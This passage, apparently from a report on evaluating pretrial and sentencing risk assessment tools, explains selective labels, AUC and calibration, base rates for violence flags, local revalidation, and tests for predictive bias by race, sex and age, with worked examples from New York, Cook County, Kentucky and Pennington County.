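The algorithm would release about 65% of white defendants and 49% of Black defendants who would have committed misconduct if released. Among those who would not have, the published figures imply release rates of roughly 85% and 83%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The average of the two gaps, weighted by the size of each category, is 7.9 percentage points, about three-quarters of the raw 10.4-point gap in the algorithm's recommendations. A simpler model inspired by the PSA produced a gap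 of 6.7 points.

Almost all of the measured discrimination consists of greater leniency toward white defendants who would have missed court or been rearrested, and little of it falls on Black defendants who would have complied. The calculation treats recorded arrests as accurate, so any label bias (error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups) carries over into the result.

Arnold and colleagues also calculated the gap using only released people and found it just 1.2 points smaller than the corrected estimate. Selective labels therefore barely changed the comparison in this case, but the researchers needed the corrected estimate to establish that. The finding may not hold in courts that detain more people or whose judges rely more on unrecorded facts.

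Extrapolation depends on defendants being randomly assigned to judges. Arnold and colleagues supported this assumption by showing that lenient and strict judges received similar defendants. Extrapolation also requires the curve to keep its shape beyond the most lenient judges, though judges need not agree on who is risky. Straight, quadratic and locally fitted lines gave gaps of 8.6, 8.0 and 7.9 points, so the choice of line made little difference in New York. It would matter much more in a court whose most lenient judge released only 60% of defendants.

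Researchers can use the correction to improve an algorithm as well as to audit one. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) used the New York judges' release decisions to measure how the inputs differed between people with the same potential outcome, and then removed those differences. The resulting algorithms eliminated the measured discrimination and predicted misconduct more accurately, because the method corrected for the missing outcomes.

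### Bounds that assume less

An evaluator who doesn't trust a fitted line can report a range instead. The low end is the rate if none of the detained people would have had the outcome, and the high end is the rate if all of them would have. Of the 100 high scorers in the first example, 60 were in jail and 10 of the 40 released missed court, so the true rate is between 10% and 70%. This range requires no assumption about how judges decide, but it is as wide as the share of people detained, which is often too wide to be useful.

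Random assignment of cases to judges narrows the range of possible rates for detained defendants. In the second example, the lenient judge detained ten people, and 18 of those released missed court. If all were released, between 18 and 28 of every 100 similar defendants would therefore miss court. The strict judge's defendants are similar, and 14 of those released missed court, so between 4 and 14 of the 20 detained would have done so, a rate of 20% to 70%. This range includes the extrapolated rate of 42.5% but not the released defendants' rate of 17.5%.

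Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, used such bounds to separate a judge's mistakes from a judge's preferences. Suppose 45% of the defendants a judge releases from the riskiest tenth miss court, while at most 30% of those the judge detains from the safest tenth would have missed it. Disliking detention or fearing missed court dates would affect how many people the judge releases, but neither preference explains releasing the riskier people and detaining the safer ones. Private information can't explain it either, because 45% is the actual rate for the people released and 30% is the highest possible rate for those detained.

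Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the 25 New York judges with the most cases, who together heard 243,118 cases. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that 20% to 32% of these judges made systematic mistakes in predicting failure to appear, depending on which characteristics they assumed could legitimately affect a judge's preferences. Where the estimates were informative, the judges reacted too little to differences in risk. The clearest mistakes concerned defendants in the safest and riskiest fifths, and they found none in the middle of the range.

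The test assumes that the researcher knows which characteristics affect how much a judge minds detaining someone. Rambachan and Ludwig allowed for race alone, race with age, and race with a felony charge. If judges are also reluctant to jail married people, for example, and married people are riskier, a deliberate choice would look like a mistake. To check the bounds, they also replaced the comparison of judges with a direct assumption about detained people's risk, ranging from the same rate as released people to about ten times that rate, and many judges still failed the test.

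These results support a narrower role for algorithms than the 2018 simulation suggests. Rambachan and Ludwig simulated a statistical rule that took over every decision from the judges who made mistakes, and evaluated it by its worst plausible result. The rule did better than those judges for most of the weights they tried giving to a needless detention, but it did no better or did worse when that weight was between 0.3 and 0.8 on their scale. Rambachan found a consistent improvement when the algorithm replaced judges only where they made systematic mistakes. All of these estimates come from cases heard before New York changed its bail law in 2019, and judges working under the new rules may not make the same mistakes.

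## Measuring how accurately a score predicts

An evaluator with scores and outcomes for the same people can check whether those who had the outcome scored higher than those who did not, and whether the predicted rates match the observed ones. An instrument can rank people well and still predict rates that are far too high or too low. Most published tests report only how well the instrument ranks people.

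### Ranking and calibration

The usual measure of how well a score ranks people is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Guides such as the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What is Validation?* call this ability to rank "discrimination", which here does not mean treating groups unfairly.

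Suppose a court releases seven people and police later rearrest three of them. Those three had scored 5, 4 and 2, and the other four had scored 4, 3, 1 and 1. Pairing each rearrested person with each of the others gives 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The person with a 5 outranks all four. The rearrested person with a 4 outranks three and ties with one, and a tie counts as half. The person with a 2 outranks two. The total is 4 + 3.5 + 2 = 9.5, so the AUC is 9.5/12, or 0.79.

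The curve in the name plots one point for each possible threshold. A point's height is the share of people with the outcome whom the instrument labels high risk, and its horizontal position is the false positive rate. The area under the curve equals the share of pairs in the right order. Because the curve covers every threshold, the area also reflects thresholds that no court would use.

Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed rates. Suppose an instrument gives 200 people a 10% risk of rearrest and another 100 people a 40% risk. It predicts 20 + 40 = 60 rearrests. If police rearrest 10 people from the first group and 20 from the second, the observed rates are 5% and 20%, half the predicted rates. The ratio of expected to observed rearrests (E/O) is 60/30 = 2, whereas a ratio of 1 would mean that the totals matched.

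Errors can cancel out and still give a ratio of 1. With 30 rearrests in each group, the total would match the prediction exactly, but the observed rates would be 15% and 30% instead of the predicted 10% and 40%. An evaluator should compare the rates at each level of risk as well as the totals.

The AUC cannot reveal a calibration error of this kind. *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) points out that halving every predicted risk leaves people in the same order, so the AUC does not change. But if the cut-offs for low, medium and high risk stay the same, halving the risks puts many people in the wrong category.

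Evaluators can check calibration even when an instrument gives points instead of probabilities. If only 30% of people with a PSA rearrest score of 5 in a county have a new arrest, judges there should not rely on the published rate of 48%, even if the scores rank local defendants well.

### What accuracy and AUC leave out

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is especially misleading when the outcome is rare. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) tested COMPAS on a sample from Broward County in which 11% of people had a new arrest for violence. COMPAS classified 89% of them correctly, the same share as a rule that predicted no such arrests would have.

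The error rates in Barenstein's corrected data imply that COMPAS was right about 66% of the time when predicting rearrest of any kind. A rule that labelled nobody high risk would have been right 64% of the time.

The AUC avoids this problem because a rule that gives everyone the same label ranks no one above anyone else, so its AUC is only 0.5. But courts make decisions using thresholds, and a higher AUC does not guarantee better results at the threshold a court uses. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues illustrated this with ten people, five of whom had the outcome. The table lists them from lowest to highest score, with Y for those who had the outcome and N for those who did not. The instrument labels everyone to the right of the slash high risk.

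| Instrument | People in order of score | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | N N N Y Y / N N Y Y Y | 0.84 | 60% |
| B | Y N N N N / Y Y Y Y N | 0.64 | 80% |
| C | N N N Y N / Y N Y Y Y | 0.88 | 80% |
| D | N N N N / Y Y Y Y N Y | 0.84 | 90% |

Instrument A ranks people much better than B but gets fewer labels right, partly because of its threshold. A would also reach 80% accuracy if it labelled the top seven people high risk. Changing the threshold would not improve C's accuracy, because C and D both already use the best possible threshold for accuracy. D still gets more labels right than C, despite its lower AUC.

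*On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024) replies that these concerns apply to any metric, not just the AUC. The objection is fair, particularly because the example judges the instruments by accuracy, which has serious faults of its own. But it does not weaken the case for reporting error rates and positive predictive value at the thresholds a court uses.

The US Justice Department uses PATTERN in federal prisons, where its scores affect whether people can earn credits toward earlier release. According to Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, its developers called it "15% more predictive" than other tools because its AUCs were about 15% higher than the others' average. The AUC for its violence scale was 0.77 to 0.78, which is high for this field. But among men in the development data whom the current version's violence scale would have rated high risk, only 35% were rearrested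 or returned to custody. The department has since acknowledged that the AUC doesn't measure how accurate the high-risk label is.

### What the reviews found

Two systematic reviews cover most of the instruments in this field. In one of them, *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial instruments, all available by December 2018. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73.

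Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, searched for tests of 11 instruments and found 36 studies from seven countries, covering 597,665 people. Their main analysis used only the 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and no developer of the instrument as an author. AUCs in those studies ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Four instruments had more than one such study.

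| Instrument | Studies | Pooled AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of Service Inventory-Revised | 6 | 0.64 | 0.60–0.68 |
| Static-99, for sexual offending | 4 | 0.66 | 0.60–0.73 |
| Psychopathy Checklist-Revised | 2 | 0.62 | 0.53–0.70 |
| Post Conviction Risk Assessment, for US federal supervision | 2 | 0.73 | 0.73–0.74 |

The two reviews found similar AUCs, but Desmarais and colleagues called the results "good to excellent" and Fazel and colleagues called them "poor to moderate". These words have no agreed scale, and Fazel and colleagues chose not to set AUC cut-offs because the published benchmarks conflict. The AUC is more informative than either label, since an AUC of 0.64 means that an instrument puts 64 of every 100 pairs in the right order, compared with 50 for guessing.

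Only two of the 36 sentencing studies reported calibration, both for Static-99. In the larger one, which followed 17,455 American men, the instrument predicted almost twice as many new sexual offenses as the records showed (an E/O ratio of 1.90). The other study found a ratio of 1.30 but was too small to rule out good calibration.

Fazel and colleagues judged that 14 of the 16 main studies had a high risk of bias. Ten used records from only one state or region, so they could have missed arrests elsewhere. Eight had problems in the analysis, such as mishandling unequal follow-up periods. The checklist they used comes from medicine and, as they acknowledge, may be too strict for research on crime, but missing arrests are a problem whichever checklist is used.

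Small studies and studies involving an instrument's developers tended to report higher AUCs. A court choosing an instrument should therefore give little weight to the developer's own test. Fazel and colleagues cite guidance that a test should include at least 100 people who had the outcome, which means following 500 people if the base rate is 20%.

Later evidence on the PSA falls in the same range or slightly below it. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, by Severson and Ferguson, used 22,387 felony cases from New Mexico between July 2017 and June 2023. The AUCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.69, close to those from a 2021 test on less data from the same county.

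### Lay people and simple models as rivals

A score with a modest AUC may still be useful if the alternative predicts less accurately. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) questioned whether COMPAS meets this condition. They recruited 400 people online, showed each 50 short descriptions of real defendants from the ProPublica data, and asked them to predict whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

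Dressel and Farid also built a statistical model that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. It was right 67% of the time, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018).

Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, objected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy. The descriptions contained little besides known predictors of rearrest, whereas a judge must sort through much irrelevant and possibly misleading information. The participants also learned after each answer whether they had been right, so they could improve, but judges rarely find out what happened to the people they sentenced.

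Lin and colleagues tested these objections with 645 participants and four sets of cases. They randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, and asked for a probability instead of a yes or no. They counted any probability above 50% as a prediction of reoffending. These are the results for the two sets of cases from Broward County.

| Outcome | Base rate | COMPAS accuracy | Lay accuracy with feedback | Lay accuracy without feedback |
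|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rearrest | 48% | 65% | 64% | 62% |
| Violent rearrest | 11% | 89% | 83% | 60% |

Lin and colleagues reproduced the original result for rearrest of any kind, and removing the feedback made little difference. For violent rearrest, lay participants' accuracy fell sharply without feedback. They had seen the base rate repeatedly but still overestimated the risk. A rule that predicted violence for nobody would have been as accurate as COMPAS, so the gap in accuracy between COMPAS and the participants does not prove that COMPAS was better at distinguishing higher-risk from lower-risk defendants.

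The comparisons of ranking are more useful. In one set of cases, from a southwestern state, 9% of people returned to prison. When the participants had detailed descriptions and no feedback, the half of the cases they rated riskiest contained 58% of the people who returned, little better than the 50% expected by chance. The half that the Level of Service Inventory-Revised rated riskiest contained 74%. When the participants had only a few relevant facts, they ranked people about as well as the statistical models did.

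Courtrooms are more like the conditions in which lay people did badly, since judges see long files and get little feedback. But neither experiment tested judges, who have training and can observe the defendant. The New York bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues compared an algorithm with real judges, though it had to estimate outcomes for the defendants the judges detained.

The finding about simple models has held up better than the finding about lay people. Lin and colleagues fitted their own model to the few facts shown to participants, and it was right 68% of the time about whether a person would be rearrested for any offense, compared with 65% for COMPAS. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a review of newer prediction methods, also found that logistic regression performed about as well as more complex models such as random forests. A court considering a long questionnaire should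 first ask how much it improves on predictions made from age and criminal record alone.

Equal accuracy does not prove that the extra questions are useless, however. In two of Lin and colleagues' sets of cases, ten additional facts improved how well the statistical model ranked people by risk but barely changed its accuracy, because few people had a predicted risk above 50% with or without them. Holsinger and colleagues add that facts such as drug use and unemployment help probation officers decide what support to offer. That may justify collecting the information for supervision, but it is not evidence that the information makes bail or sentencing forecasts more accurate.

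### Why flags for violence are usually wrong

Many studies of rearrest count petty misdemeanours together with serious felonies, as *How Much Risk, and Risk of What?* (2026), an analysis of more than 15,000 felony defendants released in New Mexico, notes. Judges worry most about violence, which is much rarer than rearrest in general. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, puts the rate of arrest for a violent felony before trial at 2% to 5% in most American jurisdictions.

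The argument turns on the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often an instrument flags people who will have the outcome than people who will not:

likelihood ratio = share flagged among people with the outcome / false positive rate

Multiplying the odds of the outcome among all defendants by the likelihood ratio gives the odds among those flagged. Suppose a court releases 1,000 defendants, and 30 of them (3%) go on to be arrested for violence. An instrument flags 40% of those 30 people and 10% of the other 970, so its likelihood ratio is 4. It flags 12 people correctly and 97 incorrectly, so its positive predictive value is 12 out of 109, or 11%.

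For half the flags to be correct, the instrument would have to find the same 12 people while wrongly flagging only 12 of the other 970, which is a likelihood ratio of about 32. The next table gives the corresponding figures for other base rates.

| Base rate | Share of flags that are correct with a likelihood ratio of 4 | Likelihood ratio needed for half to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 9 |
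| 5% | 17% | 19 |
| 3% | 11% | 32 |
| 2% | 8% | 49 |
| 1% | 4% | 99 |

Pollanen estimates that current instruments have likelihood ratios between 2 and 6. The only direct measurement in the paper is 4.3 for COMPAS, from 4,743 people in the ProPublica data, 17.3% of whom were rearrested for violence. Pollanen attributes this high base rate to a broad definition of violence. But the rate in Lin and colleagues' sample from the same county was 11%, and the size of Pollanen's sample suggests that it came from the ProPublica file that wrongly omits everyone rearrested for a non-violent offense. Those people probably had higher scores than people who weren't rearrested. If so, including them would raise the false positive rate and lower the likelihood ratio, which would strengthen Pollanen's argument.

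Similarly, in the PSA's development data, about 89% of people with the highest violence score had no new arrest for violence.

Recalibrating the instrument, for example by replacing the words "high risk" with "11% risk," would give the judge a more accurate description, but the instrument would still flag the same people. A stricter threshold can make a larger share of the flags correct, but it would miss most of the people who will be arrested for violence. Increasing both the share of flags that are correct and the share of these people who are flagged would require better information about defendants.

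These base rates come from released people, and the people judges detained may have been more dangerous. Pollanen responds that a base rate of 6% instead of 3% would still require a likelihood ratio of about 16, well above the estimated range. But the estimated likelihood ratio also comes from released people, and it could be higher or lower among everyone who comes before the court.

If 11% of flags are correct, a court would have to detain about nine flagged people to prevent one violent arrest, assuming that detention does prevent it. Whether that is acceptable depends on law and values. Federal law requires "clear and convincing evidence" of danger before detention, and in a survey that Pollanen cites, federal judges equated this standard with a probability of about 75% on average. Pollanen compares the 75% with the share of correct flags only as an analogy, because the standard sets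 how sure a judge must be that no conditions of release would keep the community safe, not how likely a violent crime must be.

A flag that is wrong eight times out of nine can still be informative. In the example, flagged people are almost four times as likely as the average defendant to be arrested for violence. That could justify an extra check-in or an offer of support, which would burden a wrongly flagged person far less than weeks in jail. Pollanen's results do not rule out such uses.

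### Testing again in each place and over time

The share of high-risk labels that are correct depends on the base rate, so an instrument can perform differently in two places even if it ranks people equally well in both. Suppose it labels 60% of people who will be rearrested as high risk, along with 30% of those who will not. Where the base rate is 30%, 46% of the people labelled high risk are rearrested, compared with 26% where the base rate is 15%. Base rates vary with policing, the length of cases and the help people get in returning to court, all of which can change after the instrument is developed.

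A revalidation of the PSA published in 2018 and funded by the tool's developer tested it across Kentucky. The AUCs for violence were between 0.64 and 0.66, according to Pollanen, so the PSA ranked defendants better than chance. However, an AUC alone doesn't show how often people with a given score were arrested for violence.

Some places test an instrument on old cases before judges use it. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research describes one such test in Pierce County, Washington, where evaluators calculated PSA scores for everyone booked into the jail in 2017 and 2018. The court had released 64% of them, so the evaluators had no outcomes for the rest. More than 90% of those booked had one of the three lowest violence scores, which left few high scorers on whom to test the violence flag.

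A test on old cases has the advantage that the scores could not have influenced the outcomes. Once judges use an instrument, they may give high scorers more supervision. If the supervision works, fewer high scorers are rearrested, and the instrument appears less accurate. Later tests therefore need records of what the court did in response to each score.

Retesting can also lead to revisions. The Nebraska Center for Justice Research (NCJR) tested the state's pretrial instrument on 28,147 defendants and calculated new weights from cases collected since the instrument was introduced. Everyday scoring also needs to be checked for mistakes. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues report that faults in PATTERN's software and in how staff used it produced wrong scores for tens of thousands of people. A test that recalculated every score correctly would have missed these errors.

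Local testing has continued. PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) covers a county in South Dakota, and the University of New Mexico's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* (2025) covers a whole state. In California, Senate Bill 36, passed in 2019, requires every pretrial services agency that uses a risk tool to validate it, as Fresno County's *Pretrial Risk Assessment* explains. The first validations were due by July 2021, and agencies must repeat them at least every three years. Sonoma County's *Sonoma SB 36 County PSA Validation* (2023) calculates separate AUCs for missed court dates, new arrests, new court filings, new convictions and new violent arrests.

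Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial tools lets the public inspect the records behind a tool's design and validation, and bars developers from withholding them as trade secrets. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires "high-risk" systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. These include AI systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

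Where no statute requires validation, courts could demand it under the rules of evidence. Slobogin (2026), in *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, argues that judges should exclude expert testimony about risk if the people in the underlying data differ significantly from the defendant. However, American courts often relax the rules of evidence at bail and sentencing hearings. In the Loomis case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court warned that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on a Wisconsin population, but it allowed the state's judges to keep using the scores.

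## Testing whether a score means the same for each group

A local validation can produce good overall figures even if the instrument overstates one group's risk and understates another's, because the two errors cancel out. Suppose 30% of white defendants and 40% of Black defendants with a score of 4 are arrested again. If the two groups are the same size, the published rate for that score is 35%, which is too high for white defendants and too low for Black defendants. An instrument has predictive bias when the same score goes with different outcome rates in different groups.

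The standard test of whether a score means the same for each group comes from education and employment, where psychologists check whether an exam predicts later grades or job performance in the same way for everyone who takes it. In *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016) were among the first to apply this test to Black and white adults in the American justice system.

### The regression test

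The evaluator fits a logistic regression of the outcome on the score, the group and the product of the two:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × score + c × group + d × (score × group)

Here group might be 1 for Black defendants and 0 for white defendants. Analysts usually start with the score alone and add the other terms one at a time.

Adding the group to the model shows whether Black and white defendants with the same score have different outcome rates, which researchers call an intercept difference. Suppose the odds ratio for the group (e to the power c) is 1.5. At a score where 20% of white defendants are rearrested, 27% of Black defendants are, and at a score where the white rate is 50%, the Black rate is 60%. A single published rate for each score would understate Black defendants' risk at every score.

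Adding the product shows whether an extra point on the score corresponds to the same increase in risk in both groups. If d is not zero, the slopes differ, and the size of the error depends on the score. The evaluator should read c before adding the product, because afterwards c describes the gap between the groups at a score of zero, a score no one can get on the PSA, whose scales start at 1.

Under the professional standards for psychological tests, a difference in either intercept or slope is a sign of predictive bias. In a sample of tens of thousands, however, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so Skeem and Lowenkamp required a p-value below 0.001 and looked mainly at the size of each difference. In a small sample, a test could easily miss a gap of several percentage points, so finding no significant difference would not mean that the score was unbiased. For example,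 if 30 of 100 Native American defendants with a given score are arrested again, the 95% confidence interval for the group's rearrest rate at that score runs from about 21% to 39%.

### Calibration plots and AUC by group

A calibration plot shows the observed outcome rate at each score, with a separate line for each group. It shows the gaps between groups in percentage points and, unlike a regression, does not assume a shape for the lines. But it splits the sample into many small cells, so each point needs a margin of error.

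Both the plot and the regression can miss errors within a group. Suppose 40% of Black defendants and 40% of white defendants with a score of 5 are rearrested. If three-quarters of each group are men, the 40% could combine a 45% rate for men with a 25% rate for women. The instrument would pass the test by race while overstating the risk for women with that score by 15 points. Evaluators can look for such errors by testing groups defined by both race and sex, though each division makes the samples smaller. DeMichele, Silver and colleagues did this at several sites in *Testing Predictive Biases at the Intersection of Race-Ethnicity and Sex*.

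Comparing AUCs instead tests whether the score ranks people equally well within each group. AUCs cannot show whether one group's predicted risks are all too high. A difference in AUC also does not prove predictive bias. If most people in one group score 3 or 4, their scores vary less, so their AUC will be lower even if each score means the same for everyone.

### Two federal tools

Skeem and Lowenkamp tested the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which federal probation officers use after conviction to decide how closely to supervise people and what services to offer them. It is not a sentencing tool, and Lowenkamp advised against using it for sentencing or release decisions without further research. Lowenkamp worked for the federal courts' Administrative Office, which developed the PCRA.

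The researchers began with 48,475 people whom they could follow for at least a year. They matched each Black person with a white person of the same sex and similar age with the same type of offense, which left 33,074 people (34,794 in the abstract). Of these, 31% of the Black people and 24% of the white people were arrested again.

In the matched sample, an extra point on the PCRA raised the odds of arrest about equally in both groups. For arrests of all kinds combined, race did not significantly improve the prediction once the score was taken into account. For violent arrests, the intercepts differed slightly. In the moderate-risk category, 14% of white people and 16% of Black people were arrested for a violent offense. The AUCs for violent arrest were 0.75 and 0.72, respectively. Skeem and Lowenkamp concluded that there was little evidence of bias.

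Matching isolates race from age, sex and offense, but a probation officer's caseload isn't matched, so results from the unmatched sample are more relevant to everyday use. In that sample, white people's odds of any arrest were 19% lower than those of Black people with the same score, and their odds of violent arrest were 26% lower. The difference for any arrest is modest. If 30% of Black people with a given score had a new arrest, about 26% of white people with that score would have one.

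On a scale that goes up to 18, Black people in the matched sample scored 7.4 on average and white people 6.2, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. Criminal history accounted for 66% of the gap, and employment and education for another 28%. Without matching, the gap was 1.9 points, and the criminal history section accounted for 73% of it. That section also includes points for being young, and the Black people in the unmatched sample were younger on average.

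A gap in average scores is not predictive bias, since the groups may have different arrest rates. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) points out that the gap can still produce disparate impact, depending on how officials use the scores. Black people have higher PCRA scores on average, so they receive more help with finding work if high scores bring that help. If high scores instead bring more conditions and closer surveillance, Black people have more chances to break a rule and go back to prison.

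The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt has argued that criminal history has become a proxy for race. Skeem and Lowenkamp rejected the term "proxy" because criminal history predicted violent arrest much better than race did. They relied mainly on violent arrests because police have less discretion over them. Their finding is a fair answer to the claim that criminal history merely stands in for race, but it does not show how much that history reflects police decisions as well as conduct.

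The federal courts also tested their pretrial tool, the Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA), on 85,369 defendants released before trial. *Revalidating the Federal Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (PTRA)*, a 2018 summary by Cohen, Lowenkamp and Hicks, reports AUCs of 0.67 to 0.73, depending on the outcome. Rearrest rates rose with each risk category for white, Black and Hispanic defendants and for men and women, and the pattern was similar in matched samples of Black and white defendants.

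Rates that rise with the score in both groups do not prove that a score means the same for each, because one group's rates could still be higher at every score. The summary does not give the rates for each group; the full analysis is in Cohen (2019), *Revalidation of the Federal PTRA*. Only 1% of the defendants were arrested for a violent offense, so even this large sample contained few such cases to compare.

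### The same tool in two places

Hamilton (2021), in *Investigating Algorithmic Risk and Race*, tested the PSA's rearrest scale on 36,298 people released in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, and 161,330 people released across Kentucky. The Cook County sample was 82% Black, and the Kentucky sample was 83% white. Hamilton grouped scores of 1–2 as low risk, 3–4 as medium and 5–6 as high.

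| Share with a new arrest | Cook County, white | Cook County, Black | Kentucky, white | Kentucky, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 8.6% | 14.2% | 6.2% | 5.3% |
| Medium risk | 16.1% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 11.9% |
| High risk | 23.5% | 25.8% | 21.7% | 21.0% |
| Everyone | 13.2% | 19.9% | 10.7% | 11.1% |
| AUC | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

In Cook County, the PSA understated Black defendants' risk of arrest relative to white defendants', most of all at the low risk level. The gap narrowed as risk increased, so the groups differed in slope as well as intercept. In Kentucky, the PSA slightly overstated Black defendants' risk at every level. The two groups' AUCs in Kentucky were almost identical, so an evaluator who compared only AUCs would have missed this difference.

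Combining the arrest rates with the share of people at each risk level shows how large the errors were. If Black defendants in Cook County had had the same arrest rates as white defendants at each level, 14.8% of them would have had a new arrest, but 19.9% did. The same calculation for Kentucky gives 12.1%, while the actual figure was 11.1%. Black defendants in Kentucky were much more likely than white defendants to be classed as high risk (16% against 10%), although the two groups had nearly the same overall arrest rate.

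Some of the Cook County gap may come from grouping the scores. If a larger share of Black than white defendants in the low category scored 2 instead of 1, the Black defendants' rate would be higher even if each score meant the same for both races. In Kentucky, where Black defendants also had higher scores overall, grouping would tend to hide the overstatement rather than create it.

The errors ran in opposite directions, so no single correction to the PSA would have fixed both. Differences in policing, release decisions and the people who come to court could all have contributed. A finding that an instrument is unbiased in one place is therefore weak evidence that it is unbiased in another.

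### Native American defendants in Pennington County

Native Americans make up about 10% of the residents of Pennington County, South Dakota, but about half of the people in its jail. *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) tested the PSA on 4,570 closed cases from June 2018 to December 2021. In all of them, the court had released the defendant on a promise to return, without bail. Native American defendants accounted for 63% of the cases and white defendants for 32%.

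| Score on each scale | Missed court, Native American | Missed court, white | Rearrested, Native American | Rearrested, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 16% | 17% | 12% |
| 2 | 44% | 18% | 29% | 23% |
| 3 | 40% | 30% | 31% | 29% |
| 4 | 38% | 33% | 40% | 37% |
| 5 | 45% | 38% | 48% | 50% |
| 6 | 40% | 47% | 52% | 43% |

The share of white defendants who missed court rose steadily with the failure-to-appear score, but among Native American defendants the share was highest at the lowest score. The AUC was 0.64 for white defendants and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, for Native American defendants. Zottola and colleagues recommended that the county stop using this score to set release conditions and use it, if at all, to offer voluntary help with getting to court.

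The county's record-keeping may explain part of this result. Staff could record only the first failure in each case, so defendants who were rearrested before missing a court date could not later be counted as missing one. Pending charges and past convictions raise the scores for both outcomes, so many people with high failure-to-appear scores may have been rearrested first, which would lower their recorded rate of missed court dates. The effect would be stronger among Native American defendants, who had more rearrests.

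The published figures are also hard to reconcile. According to the summary, about two-thirds of people neither missed court nor had a new arrest. But each outcome occurred in 37% of cases, and if no case could have both, only about a quarter had neither. The data also lacked release dates, so the researchers could not account for how long each person was at risk of either outcome. The results are a good reason not to rely on the failure-to-appear score in this county, but they do not establish that it gives higher scores to Native American defendants who are less likely to miss court.

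The rearrest score did better, with AUCs of 0.61 for Native American defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Zottola and colleagues found no predictive bias in it because the slopes did not differ significantly. They did not count intercept differences as bias, but there was a small one in their model. At the same score, Native American defendants' odds of rearrest were 18% higher (p = 0.022). This would count as bias at the conventional 0.05 level but not under Skeem and Lowenkamp's stricter rule.

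Zottola and colleagues also list eight earlier PSA validations that tested for differences by race. Five found predictive bias in the failure-to-appear score, three in the rearrest score and none in the violence score. Violent arrests are so rare that some tests of the violence score may have had little chance of finding a difference. One of the eight, the Kentucky validation, found no bias in the rearrest score, but Hamilton found an intercept difference in the same data. When the gap is only about one percentage point, whether an evaluator finds bias can depend on how they group the scores and which differences they count as bias.

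### Sex and age

Women often have lower rearrest rates than men with similar records. If developers leave sex out of an instrument, they fit one set of weights to everyone, and the rearrest rate for each score ends up close to the men's rate because most defendants are men. The same score then means a lower risk for women than for men. For example, women with a 25% risk of rearrest can receive a score that corresponds to a 40% rate.

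The PCRA does not use sex, and Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp found in a separate study that it overestimated women's risk. Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* discusses that research. Developers can correct this by adding sex to the formula or by publishing separate rates for men and women. Either remedy requires courts to accept that men and women with the same record may receive different estimates. In the Loomis case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of gender in COMPAS, reasoning that it improved accuracy.

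Scores do not need to be adjusted for sex everywhere. In Pennington County, 36% of women and 38% of men had a new arrest, and rearrest rates did not differ significantly between women and men with the same rearrest score. Lowering women's scores there would have introduced an error.

A score can also mean different things at different ages, even when the formula already includes age. According to Palo Alto University, the PCRA overestimates recidivism among older people and underestimates it among younger people. A few broad age bands may not capture how much risk falls as people get older.

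### Does COMPAS predict anything beyond youth or race?

COMPAS scores correspond to broadly similar rearrest rates across races, but an instrument with this property might still do little more than identify young people. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposed testing for this by checking whether COMPAS predicts rearrest within two years better than it predicts being under 25 or being Black.

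COMPAS scores have an AUC of 0.702 for rearrest, 0.690 for being under 25 and 0.679 for being Black, so they identify people under 25 almost as well as they identify people with a new arrest. Some overlap is unavoidable because young people are rearrested more often and COMPAS uses age.

Beyond comparing AUCs, Coston's test converts the COMPAS score into three probabilities for each person, one each for rearrest, age and race, using part of the data to fit the conversion. It measures each prediction's error with log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what was true. A probability of 80% for something true gives a loss of 0.22, and a probability of 20% gives a loss of 1.61. A statistical test then compares each person's loss for rearrest with the loss for age or race. COMPAS passes only if the loss for rearrest is significantly lower.

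It did not pass for age or race. The p-value for age was about 1. For race it was 0.0255, just above the limit of 0.025 that Coston set to allow for running two tests. Tables in the paper's appendix, however, list race as passing.

Coston calls these results inconclusive. The procedure limits the chance of passing an instrument that should fail, but not the chance of the opposite error, so a failure means only that the data did not establish that COMPAS predicts rearrest better.

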